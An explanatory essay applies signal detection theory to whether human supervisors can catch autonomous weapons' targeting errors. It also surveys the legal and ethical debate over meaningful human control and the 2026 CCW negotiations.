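# Can a human supervisor catch an autonomous weapon's targeting errors? A signal detection analysis

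## The supervisor's task and how signal detection theory measures it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense defines the term in nearly the same words and, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator can override but that need no operator to fire. Such a system can make a misidentification, which means labeling a friendly aircraft, a civilian vehicle or some other protected object as a lawful target. Many proposals for governing these weapons address this danger by having a person, the supervisor, watch the system and veto attacks that look wrong. How much safety the veto adds depends on how often the supervisor would notice a misidentification. Signal detection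 theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, offers a way to measure this.

Suppose an air defence battery picks up an object on radar. The battery's software compares the track's speed, height and course with stored profiles. It also sends an IFF query (identification friend or foe, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer), gets no reply and labels the track hostile. The supervisor sees a symbol, the label and a few figures on a screen, and has seconds before launch to decide whether the label is wrong. A veto saves the crew if the track is a friendly jet with a broken transponder, but leaves the people below undefended if it is an incoming missile.

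The US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three pilots. *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) gives these losses as an example of the errors caused by requiring people to veto attacks quickly.

### Consent, override, or neither

Once a machine has picked a target, the weapon may wait for a supervisor's approval before firing, fire unless the supervisor overrides it in time, or attack with no human involvement after launch. Noel Sharkey, then chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, placed these three arrangements on a five-level scale he wrote for states debating autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

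| Level | Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about the target before starting any attack | No attack | The ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | No attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a person must approve | No attack | Unacceptable |
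| 4 | A program selects the target and a person has a limited time to veto | Attack goes ahead | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects the target and attacks with no human involvement | Attack goes ahead | Unacceptable |

Consent is level 3, override is level 4, and level 5 has no supervisor to measure. Sharkey rejects both consent and override. His objection to level 3 is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. He cites an experiment by Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong. He adds that level 4's short time limit leaves no time for doubt, and that an attack which proceeds by default undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians. This legal objection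 would hold even if supervisors caught every error.

The labels are imprecise in practice. When Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted the scale, they described level 4 as a program "supervised by a human who retains the power to override its choices". They left out the time limit, so the description fits a supervisor with ten minutes as well as one with ten seconds. In the Pentagon's terms, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised weapon selects its own targets and leaves the operator a chance to intervene. People routinely confuse such categories, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in July 2026 while the directive was awaiting an update. For detection, an arrangement's name matters less than what the supervisor can see before the deadline and what happens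 if the supervisor doesn't respond by then.

### Evidence that the machine is wrong

The theory grew out of problems much like the battery's. *Statistical Decision Theory* (Ashby and Wenger, 2023) traces the theory's vocabulary of hits, misses and false alarms to the Second World War, when crews had to decide whether to attack a possible enemy submarine. Researchers at the University of Michigan and MIT gave the problem a mathematical form in the early 1950s. *The theory of signal detectability* (Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, 1954) considers an observer who receives a varying voltage and must decide whether its source is noise alone or a signal plus noise, and derives the best possible receiver for several such cases. *The human use of information* (Tanner and Swets, 1954) reports that people in the receiver's role tended toward the behaviour that maximises expected gain. The idea has an older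 root in psychology, where Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that the felt heaviness of a weight is a measurement with random error. According to the signal detection entry in OECS, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, it follows that someone who calls the lighter of two weights the heavier need not be guessing, because on that occasion it did feel heavier. Likewise, a supervisor may let a friendly aircraft be destroyed because the track really looked hostile.

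To apply the theory, we first have to define the signal. The battery's software tries to detect hostile aircraft, whereas the supervisor's signal is a mistake by the software. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, define the signal this way for human oversight of AI in general. From here on, the signal is "the machine is wrong" and "yes" means a veto, so every engagement ends in one of four ways.

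| | Supervisor vetoes | Supervisor lets it proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine is wrong | Hit: a wrong engagement stopped | Miss: a wrong engagement allowed |
| Machine is right | False veto: a right engagement stopped | A right engagement allowed |

A "hit" here is a wrong engagement that the supervisor stops. The hit rate is the share of wrong engagements stopped, and the false veto rate is the share of right engagements stopped. Every wrong engagement is either a hit or a miss, so the miss rate is one minus the hit rate.

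In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy explains the model with a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps and half sees an outline. The walker's brain combines these cues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that someone is there. The supervisor's cues might be a climb rate that does not suit a missile, a course along an airliner's route, or an IFF reply that flickered and vanished, and they combine into a number x, the strength of the evidence that the machine is wrong. The value of x tends to be higher when the machine is wrong than when it is right, but it varies between engagements in both cases because some hostile missiles fly oddly and some friendly jets fly exactly as a missile would.

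The values of x form two overlapping bell curves, one for right engagements and one for wrong ones. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is the supervisor's sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the evidence can't help the supervisor tell wrong engagements from right ones. The supervisor sets a criterion, the amount of evidence of error that will trigger a veto. The hit rate is the share of the area under the wrong-engagement curve that lies above the criterion, and the false veto rate is the same share for the right-engagement curve.

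Nobody can observe x, but one can work back to d′ from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false veto rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the mean. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

A supervisor who stops 21 of 25 wrong engagements and 4 of 25 right ones has a hit rate of 84% and a false veto rate of 16%, so d′ is about 1 − (−1) = 2. (OECS uses the same figures for a test of memory for faces.) The subtraction gives the distance between the two peaks. A false veto rate of 16% puts the criterion one standard deviation above the peak for right engagements, and a hit rate of 84% puts it one standard deviation below the peak for wrong engagements, so the peaks are two standard deviations apart.

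A second supervisor stops 98% of wrong engagements and 50% of right ones. Since z(98%) is about 2 and z(50%) is 0, d′ is again about 2, so the two supervisors tell wrong engagements from right ones equally well. The second vetoes on less evidence, which lowers the share of correct decisions to 74%, compared with the first supervisor's 84%, when right and wrong engagements are equally common.

A second formula captures that difference. It gives the position of the criterion relative to the midpoint between the two peaks:

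c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false veto rate)]

The first supervisor has c = 0 and the colleague has c of about −1. A positive c means reluctance to veto. (Landy measures the criterion from the peak of the noise curve instead, so values of c from different authors may not be comparable.) With d′ fixed at 2, moving the criterion along produces these pairs:

| Criterion c | Hit rate | False veto rate |
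|---|---|---|
| −1 (vetoes readily) | 98% | 50% |
| 0 | 84% | 16% |
| +1 | 50% | 2% |
| +2 (vetoes very seldom) | 16% | 0.1% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots such pairs, with the false veto rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. Each value of d′ has its own curve. When d′ is 0, the curve is the diagonal, where the supervisor stops wrong and right engagements equally often. As d′ grows, the curve bows toward the top left corner, where the supervisor would stop every wrong engagement and no right one. At a false veto rate of 16%, a supervisor with a d′ of 1 catches half the misidentifications, one with a d′ of 2 catches 84%, and one with a d′ of 3 catches 98%.

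The area under the curve is the probability that, given one wrong engagement and one right one, the supervisor finds the wrong one more suspicious. For d′ = 2, it is about 92%. A researcher can trace the whole curve by asking people to rate their confidence on a scale and treating each step of the scale as a separate criterion.

Much of the argument about human vetoes depends on whether a change moves the supervisor along a curve or to a better one. An order to be more careful about friendly aircraft moves the criterion, which produces more hits but also more false vetoes. Getting more hits without more false vetoes requires a higher d′. Ashby and Wenger report that thousands of applications support this distinction, with signal strength mostly affecting d′ and rewards and penalties mostly affecting the criterion. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists several obstacles that make it harder for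 people who oversee AI systems to notice and tell apart the relevant cues, including poor interfaces, too little presentation time, and deficits of attention, motivation or training. Where the supervisor should be on the curve depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how often the machine is wrong.

The same tools can show how consent and override differ. A supervisor with the 84% and 16% rates might fail to respond in time in one engagement out of ten, whether the machine is right or wrong. If the weapon needs consent, each lapse counts as a veto, and the rates become about 86% and 24%. If the weapon fires unless someone overrides it, each lapse lets the attack through, and the rates become about 76% and 14%. In both cases d′ drops to about 1.8. The choice between consent and override determines which error a lapse can cause, much as a shift of the criterion would, but doesn't improve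 the supervisor's ability to tell correct targeting from errors.

Measuring a supervisor's performance requires records of engagements in which the machine identified the target correctly as well as those in which it didn't, including the uneventful ones. A file of friendly-fire accidents contains misses, but calculating a hit rate also requires the number of misidentifications that supervisors stopped, and calculating d′ requires the number of false vetoes as well. Small samples are also a problem. A supervisor who has seen three misidentifications and stopped all three has a hit rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. One standard correction, which OECS describes, subtracts half a case from the count, so three out of three becomes 83%. The correction is large because there are only three cases, and a good machine will produce few more.

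### Two detectors in a row

The software that labelled the track is also a detector. It weighs evidence, and it has its own sensitivity and a threshold above which it labels a track hostile. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) points out that one can analyse a human, a machine or the two together in the same terms. The supervisor sees only what the software passes on. Hostile tracks that the software labelled harmless never come up for a veto, so a veto cannot correct those errors. Every misidentified track that the supervisor does see has already passed the software's threshold.

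Some invented numbers show how the two interact. Of 1,000 tracks that cross the radar, 100 are hostile and 900 are friendly or civilian. The classifier has a d′ of 3, and the supervisor has the rates from the worked example, 84% and 16%.

| | Low machine threshold | High machine threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks the classifier labels hostile | 84 | 50 |
| Misidentifications | 20 | 1 |
| Base rate (share of proposed engagements that are wrong) | 20% | 2% |
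| Misidentifications that get past the supervisor | 3 | 0.2 |
| Hostile tracks the system engages after vetoes | 71 | 42 |

The base rate is therefore partly a design choice. If an engineer raises the threshold, the supervisor has fewer errors to find, but more hostile aircraft get through unchallenged.

A fair test of the supervisor's worth compares the supervised system with a classifier working alone that makes the same number of misidentifications. Comparing the two at the same threshold overstates the supervisor's worth, because an engineer can also reduce wrong attacks by raising the threshold. In this example, a classifier working alone, with its threshold set to allow the same three misidentifications, would engage about 62 hostile tracks. With the low threshold and the supervisor, the system engages 71. The supervisor therefore adds about nine engagements or, equivalently, saves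 some number of lives at a fixed level of defence. This gain is real but much smaller than the drop from 20 misidentifications to 3 would suggest. It also depends on the generous assumption that the supervisor keeps a d′ of 2 on the tracks the classifier misidentified. If both use the same radar returns, they may well make the same errors.

Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analyzed the general case, found in cockpits, power plants and factories, where an automatic monitor alerts a person who then confirms or rejects its verdict. They modeled the monitor and the person as detectors on noisy, partly correlated channels. Designers usually set the monitor's threshold to the value that is best for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the pair, and that choosing the threshold with the person's workload in mind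 can greatly improve it. Even an accurate published error rate for a targeting classifier is therefore not enough to predict how the classifier and its supervisor will perform together.

### What the model takes for granted

The simple version of the theory makes assumptions that may not hold for a missile battery. One is that every event belongs to exactly one of two categories. An aircraft is either friendly or not, but a truck that carries both food and ammunition is harder to classify. Parasuraman and colleagues developed their "fuzzy" version of the theory for events that belong partly to both categories.

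Another assumption is that the two bell curves are equally wide. Ashby and Wenger note that real ROC curves are often lopsided in a way that suggests unequal widths. There is reason to expect the same of misidentifications, because some are obvious and others look almost exactly like a real target. If the curve for wrong engagements is 1.5 times as wide as the other, with the peaks two units apart, the formula for d′ gives 1.7 for a supervisor who vetoes fairly readily and 2.2 for one who seldom does, though both are equally able to tell wrong engagements from correct ones. The area under the ROC curve is a safer measure in such cases, but estimating it requires several points on the curve.

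The formulas also treat the criterion as fixed, but Landy cites experiments in which it drifted within a single block of trials. Drift blurs the estimate of c and also worsens performance. If the criterion varies randomly with a standard deviation of one, a supervisor whose true d′ is 2 performs like one whose d′ is 1.4. A tired or rattled supervisor could lose hits this way even if their eyesight is unchanged.

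The model also assumes that the supervisor makes one judgement at a time, about one item, from evidence that has already arrived. In practice, a supervisor may have a dozen tracks on the screen, and the evidence on each builds up by the second. The equation for d′ does not include time, so time has to be brought in separately to explain why d′ is lower at five seconds than at fifty. More elaborate versions of the theory include response time, but they need far more data than any battery is likely to produce.

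Signal detection theory addresses only some of the questions about the veto. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini) gives the person three roles: a fail-safe against the machine's errors, someone who can be held accountable, and a moral agent who takes the decision to use force. Hit rates and false veto rates bear directly only on the fail-safe role, though they have some indirect bearing on accountability. On Devitt's (2023) account of moral responsibility in *Meaningful Human Command*, a person is not to blame for an outcome they could not have foreseen, so a supervisor whose d′ was close to zero is a poor candidate for blame, whatever the regulations say about who held the veto. The rates do not bear on the moral role, because someone can accept every number in the tables above and still think it wrong for a machine to decide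 who dies.

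## The case for requiring a human decision on each attack

People who object on moral grounds to machines choosing whom to kill usually ask for more than a human veto. Their standard, *meaningful human control*, arose from a dispute over British policy. A minister had promised Parliament that weapons would "always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let a drone fire based on its own sensor data, and said this would be lawful if the software properly assessed the legal principles. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, pointed out that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission. A promise of human control therefore means little until the government says how much control it intends.

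The group set three minimum requirements for each attack. First, the operator and the planners must have adequate information about the target area, the mission's objectives, the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects, and the reason the system proposed a particular object as a target. Second, an operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

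The second requirement rules out override, where the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. Consent can meet the requirements, but only if the operator has the information. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, gives the example of a person who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and knows nothing else. This person consents to every attack but has a d′ of zero.

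An "attack" here can be larger than a single shot. The memorandum discusses sensor-fused munitions, which search an area of ground for a signature such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first match. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. The commander never sees the final target, but if the area is small and the search short, the commander can find out beforehand what else is there. The commander exercises this kind of control before launch, and it doesn't involve a veto.

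Article 36 (2016) set out the legal basis in a background paper to remarks by Richard Moyes, its managing partner. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to verify the objective, choose the means, and cancel or suspend the attack in certain circumstances. Moyes takes "those" to mean humans. A machine that matches heat patterns is carrying out a process that a commander anticipated, not applying the law. So a person must make a legal judgment about each attack and be able to act on it, however capable the machine becomes.

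The effect of requiring a human decision on each attack depends on where one attack ends and the next begins. If a single attack could cover a province for a week, one approval would satisfy the rule for everything the weapon hit. Moyes fears that autonomy will stretch the concept of an attack in this way. For the same reason, he doubts that national weapons reviews are enough, since the reviewers would be applying legal tests that the weapon under review was helping to loosen. The same doubt applies to proposals to certify the weapon instead of relying on a human veto.

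### What the person is there to do

Of the three roles that Amoroso and Tamburrini give the person, only the fail-safe role is a claim about catching errors. They point out that image-recognition systems, in tests designed to fool them, have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. People don't make those mistakes. A machine with a better average record than a soldier's could therefore still fail where the soldier would not, and a person in the loop might catch those failures. The argument depends on the person and the machine making errors in different cases, which is when a second detector helps most. That is plausible if the person can see the object itself, but less so if they are looking at a symbol that the software has put on a screen.

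In the accountability role, the person who decides on each attack can be held responsible under criminal law. Assigning responsibility is harder without such a person, because convicting someone of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or knowledge. If an autonomous weapon kills civilians through a bizarre perceptual error, the commander can plead that nobody could have foreseen it, and the programmers and manufacturers can plead that they had only limited parts in the decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that compensation from the state would not solve this problem, because it repairs harm without punishing anyone.

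A supervisor who detects few errors can still, in most respects, be held accountable for an attack. One who knows that the machine is wrong in one engagement out of fifty, and approves anyway, is responsible for taking that risk, though not for missing an error that nothing on the screen revealed. Accountability requires the supervisor to understand the machine's general reliability, but it does not require a high hit rate. However, a state that puts an ill-informed supervisor at the console mainly to take the blame would meet the requirement only nominally.

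The third role, moral agent, depends even less on the supervisor's ability to detect errors. Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who holds that when an autonomous weapon attacks, no one decides whether the target should live or die, and that this is profoundly disrespectful. On this view, a human decision has value even when the person decides no better than the machine would have.

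Supporters of this requirement are often more critical of the human veto than their opponents assume. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that ever faster weapons would reduce override to an illusion of control, and that automation bias is worse when a person can only reverse what the machine has already decided. They would set a strict default and let states agree on exceptions.

| Use of the weapon | Least human involvement they would accept |
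|---|---|
| Default | A person picks the target, or chooses among targets a program suggests |
| Targets that people selected during planning | A person approves the attack after confirming that nothing relevant has changed |
| People or crewed vehicles, in places without civilians such as the high seas or a desert | A person approves the attack |
| Purely defensive fire at objects, such as incoming shells | A person supervises and can override |

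An air defence battery meant to fire only at missiles belongs in the last row only if its software correctly distinguishes missiles from aircraft. The supervisor is there because the software may be wrong. Each time the software labels a friendly jet a missile, the battery applies the rule for unmanned targets to a crewed aircraft. The exception is safe only to the extent that the classifier is accurate or the supervisor can correct it.

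### If the machine makes fewer mistakes than people

In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) accept for the sake of argument that machines could come to distinguish soldiers from civilians better than people do, but they still object to fully autonomous weapons. They argue that the laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them, so a soldier can always decline to fire. A machine programmed to attack whatever the law allows would always attack every lawful target.

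Shany and Shereshevsky take their best example from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who retells a story of George Orwell's. In the Spanish Civil War, Orwell held his fire when an enemy soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands, though he had every right to shoot. Shany and Shereshevsky stress that Orwell could have done otherwise, so neither man's fate was settled in advance, and they regard that openness as part of human dignity. They don't rest their case on his compassion, because critics can reply that soldiers also feel rage and kill civilians.

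A signal detection analysis would count Orwell's decision not to shoot as a false veto, because the man was a lawful target and a machine that proposed shooting him would have been right. A supervisor who sometimes spared such people would have a lower measured d′ than an equally perceptive colleague who never did. Hit rates therefore can't refute or support Shany and Shereshevsky's argument, since they value some decisions that the scoring counts as mistakes.

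However, their argument seems to depend on what the supervisor can see and how long the supervisor has to decide. Orwell could see the man holding up his trousers, whereas someone with a radar symbol and eight seconds is formally free to hold fire but has little occasion for mercy. Shany and Shereshevsky define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. A bare override would satisfy that definition, but the freedom they care about seems to require more. A drone operator watching a man on video is much more likely to have that freedom than the crew of a missile battery.

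They add two caveats. If autonomous weapons greatly reduced suffering in war, that benefit might outweigh the loss of choice. Part of the argument also depends on the law being permissive, and a machine built to show more restraint than the law demands would weaken that part, although they see few signs that states plan to build one. They don't think existing law settles the matter. They find no explicit rule in the laws of war that requires human control, so they look for support in human rights law and in the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies.

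### What the rules ask for

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation most closely associated with the laws of war, wants states to write such a rule. On 18 November 2026, it warned states to act now to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Six days later, its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that people must stay in control of how wars are fought, whatever weapons or methods they use (ICRC, 2026). Article 36 also wants a treaty, and its *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) proposes a ban on systems that target people directly and duties to keep the rest under meaningful control.

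US policy on autonomy in weapons uses different wording. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon updated in 2023, calls for designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

"Appropriate" and "meaningful" are about equally vague. Moyes conceded in 2016 that any adjective would stay vague until states spelled out the elements of control. He preferred "meaningful" because it sets a general threshold, whereas what is appropriate varies with the context. The nouns "judgment" and "control" differ more. A commander who switches on an autonomous battery for the night has exercised judgment over the use of force, even with no later say over individual tracks. Control suggests that somebody can still change what happens. But even the ICRC's phrase refers to "the use of force" in general, and only Article 36's original wording ties the requirement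 to each individual attack.

States have been trying to settle the question under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the draft a fit basis for negotiations. The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and halfway through that week the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots reported in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported a binding instrument.

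That majority did not get the negotiations it wanted. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night in detail from a pro-treaty standpoint. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft on screen proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the prohibitions. By half past three, the delegates had dropped both and agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". That wording sets no standard of human control and leaves open whether the instrument will be binding. The choice between "meaningful control" and "appropriate judgment" is left to further talks, where, as Løvold notes, Russia or the United States can veto any move towards binding rules.

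### What the view assumes about the supervisor

A rule can require a person to decide, but how well the person decides depends on conditions that the rule may not secure. Additional Protocol I, for example, requires an attack to be cancelled if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one. A supervisor who seldom notices misidentifications can comply fully with this duty and still stop very few of them. The supervisor can act as a fail-safe only if their d′ is well above zero on the engagements that the machine got wrong. Article 36's demand that operators know why the system proposed a target is in effect a demand for a higher d′. It will succeed if the explanation includes evidence that the supervisor can check. An explanation that only restates the radar track gives the supervisor no better grounds for doubt.

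Requiring a human decision on each attack also works only if the supervisor has enough time for each one. Article 36 accepted in 2013 that control stops being meaningful when a system carries out multiple attacks that each call for specific and timely consideration. Suppose, for illustration, that examining a proposed attack properly takes 20 seconds and the system proposes six a minute. The supervisor can examine half of them. If the weapon needs consent to fire, the supervisor must either delay the other half, perhaps while missiles are arriving, or approve them without examining them. If the weapon fires unless overridden, the unexamined half go ahead, and a supervisor who would have caught 84% of the errors with enough time catches 42%. Asking for approval earlier would give the supervisor more time, but information about a target area goes out of date, as Article 36 observed in 2016.

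Attention matters to all three roles. Someone who approves an attack without thinking is a poor fail-safe, and it's hard to see how they are exercising moral agency. Advocates of human control tend to picture a person who weighs each attack as though it were the only one, but a supervisor may be reviewing the four-hundredth proposal of the week after 399 correct ones. Article 36's requirement of a positive act cannot ensure that this supervisor is still checking, because the person who presses the fire button whenever the light comes on also performs a positive act each time.

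## The case against resting safety on a human veto

Air defence crews have been close to this position since the 1980s. Many people who have studied them doubt that a veto adds much safety, but they disagree about what to do instead. Some want the law to require far more than a person at a console. Others think the person is the weaker detector and would focus on testing the weapon and limiting its use before it fires.

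### A warm body at the console

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems, examined five shootdowns of airliners and friendly military aircraft, and concluded that human control had become meaningless in two senses. In some engagements, the system is too fast and too complicated for the operator to deliberate. And as successive upgrades gave more tasks to the software, the word "control" came to cover less. The paper found these problems even though air defence seems like the easy case for human control, since the weapons fire at objects in the sky over a known area and someone at a console can stop them. At least 89 militaries operate such systems.

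Bode and Watts are most concerned with how a few seconds of supervision came to seem normal. Armed forces bought systems that worked that way and kept upgrading them, and a low standard took hold without announcement or debate. If diplomats write "human control" into a treaty, states may therefore think their existing batteries already comply. Since 1987, US law has barred ballistic missile defences from firing without an "affirmative human decision", a term that nobody has defined. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that developers and users believe they can satisfy such rules with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

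Bode and Watts propose writing three conditions into international law, alongside the power to abort an attack. The operator must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, understand the situation around the target, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice. Like Article 36's demand for information, the first two conditions are meant to raise d′. Bode and Watts would treat the conditions as limits on what states may develop, and they warn that training alone is not enough to meet them.

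Their evidence has the usual limit of accident files: all five cases are failures, so they can't yield a hit rate.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, explains why such failures were likely. The system has a semi-automatic mode, which needs an operator's consent to fire, and an automatic mode, which fires unless an operator overrides it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse, and the army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched it on in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to work through each engagement. The army came to trust it, and then reduced its crews' training and experience.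 In 1992, eleven years before the Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, Hawley wrote a paper warning of trouble.

Hawley argues that automation removes the work that keeps operators alert and practised, and leaves them with work people do badly. The general who asked for the laboratory's help after the shootdowns described the watch as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute, the operator has to use skills that may have faded to make sense of a situation the software has been handling. Hawley calls reliable supervision of such a system "an unreasonable performance expectation".

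Hawley doesn't oppose automation, however. A crew that checked every track during a mass missile attack could be overwhelmed. He wants crews who expect the machine to fail and have the expertise to recognise when it does, and a development process that lets engineers change the design after trials. He also admits that specialists in his field are good at predicting what kinds of error will occur but poor at predicting how many or when. His account makes a low hit rate plausible but can't be used to estimate it.

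### Certifying the weapon

Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, ran the Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey used against consent, but she sees the same human weaknesses as a reason to rely less on the operator. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for the magazine Technology and Society, she argues that "meaningful human certification" should replace meaningful human control. A senior official would decide in advance that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Separately, engineers would have to show through rigorous testing that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. Manufacturers and armed forces would carry the burden of proof, under international standards that don't yet exist. US manufacturers would also lose their protection from liability for battlefield accidents.

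By this test, Cummings would already approve a Tomahawk missile aimed at a well-mapped building. She rejected weapons that used machine learning to find moving targets, because a vision system that recognised an upright school bus could fail when the bus lay on its side, and objects in unusual positions are common in battle. She made that judgment in 2019, and computer vision has improved since. Her underlying rule allows for such improvement, because it has people identify moving targets only until a machine does it better, after which there is an obligation to use the machine.

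Supporters of this approach point to machines that people already trust. Navy pilots keep their hands off the stick during an F/A-18 catapult launch because manual correction makes a crash more likely, according to Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. Small Wars Journal (2026) cites an analysis of 56.7 million miles in which Waymo's driverless cars had fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But engineers could measure both machines repeatedly in the conditions where they operate, and a targeting classifier has no such record for a war that hasn't started.

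Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons compare machines with an ideal soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. The advocacy group Human Rights Watch, for example, has described a soldier who realises that children are playing with toy guns and holds fire. Heller replaces this soldier with a terrified recruit who hasn't slept for 36 hours and recently saw a friend die. He also cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and another that put the share in Afghanistan at 50%.

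Some of the experiments that Heller cites separate sensitivity (d′) from criterion. Joshua Correll and colleagues showed people brief images of Black and white men holding guns or harmless objects, and asked them to decide quickly whether to shoot. The men's race did not affect d′, which measured how well participants told guns from phones or wallets, but it shifted the criterion, so that participants shot Black men on less evidence. In a naval test with six 18-minute scenarios, experienced officers judging the threat from incoming aircraft showed the same biases as trainees.

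Heller argues that a supervisor shares these weaknesses and has others that come from working with a machine. Automation bias grows as the machine becomes more reliable, and reminders that it can fail may lead people to trust it too little. The people who program and activate a weapon can also be wrong, but they have more time and aren't deciding in the middle of a battle. Heller therefore sides with Cummings.

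Even if machines come to outperform soldiers, a weaker detector can still improve a stronger one. Suppose the classifier has a d′ of 3 and a supervisor with independent evidence has a d′ of 2. Combining the two sources optimally would give a d′ of √(3² + 2²), or about 3.6. If the supervisor's d′ were only 1, the combined d′ would still be about 3.2. A veto uses the supervisor's evidence less efficiently, but it may still help. Heller's case against the supervisor therefore requires another premise, that the supervisor either has no independent evidence or won't use it.

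Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, gives one reason to expect that supervisors won't use their veto. Militaries rightly test a weapon together with its operators. If the combination performs badly, engineers often change the display or the training so that operators accept the weapon's correct answers more often. Davidovic imagines testers who distrust a good classifier whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The engineers remove the misleading information, and the testers start to agree with the machine. Operators may then also agree with it when there is a real school bus next to the target.

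Rare errors make this problem worse. If the machine is right in 98 test trials out of 100, a supervisor who approves everything is correct 98% of the time. A supervisor with the 84% and 16% rates from the earlier example is correct only 84% of the time. Engineers who tune the display for overall accuracy will therefore teach operators not to veto. Davidovic would keep a person in the loop wherever that person makes the system safer, and doubts there is a moral reason to do so elsewhere.

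### Decisions before the engagement

Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, looks for human judgment in a weapon's design and development, in operational planning, and in the engagement itself. Writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, Trabucco imagines a drone that prompts its operator to approve a strike on a vehicle 15 seconds before the vehicle is due to enter a residential area. The operator is still deliberating when the drone fires with one second left, and six noncombatants die. Trabucco thinks it would be a mistake to ask only whether the operator had control, because developers had set the limits on the drone's behaviour and a planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. A later piece in Just Security describes control as a series of judgments throughout the system's life.

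Design choices can affect what the supervisor does during the engagement. A supervisor may decide differently if the screen shows a 95% chance that the target is hostile than if it shows a 5% chance that it isn't. The evidence is the same, so a different decision would mean the wording had shifted the criterion. Trabucco also objects to all three of Article 36's requirements, arguing that the laws of war already require adequate information, that accountability matters only after the attack, and that requiring a positive act for each attack gives up much of the advantage of autonomy.

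US policy also spreads responsibility across everyone who designs, approves, commands or operates a weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, and it requires realistic testing and legal review. Considering all these stages helps identify many points at which people could prevent a misidentification. It helps less in deciding when a weapon has too little human control, since people designed and approved every weapon. Trabucco doesn't claim that the stages add up to meaningful control. Cummings's proposal is more demanding because a weapon can fail the test.

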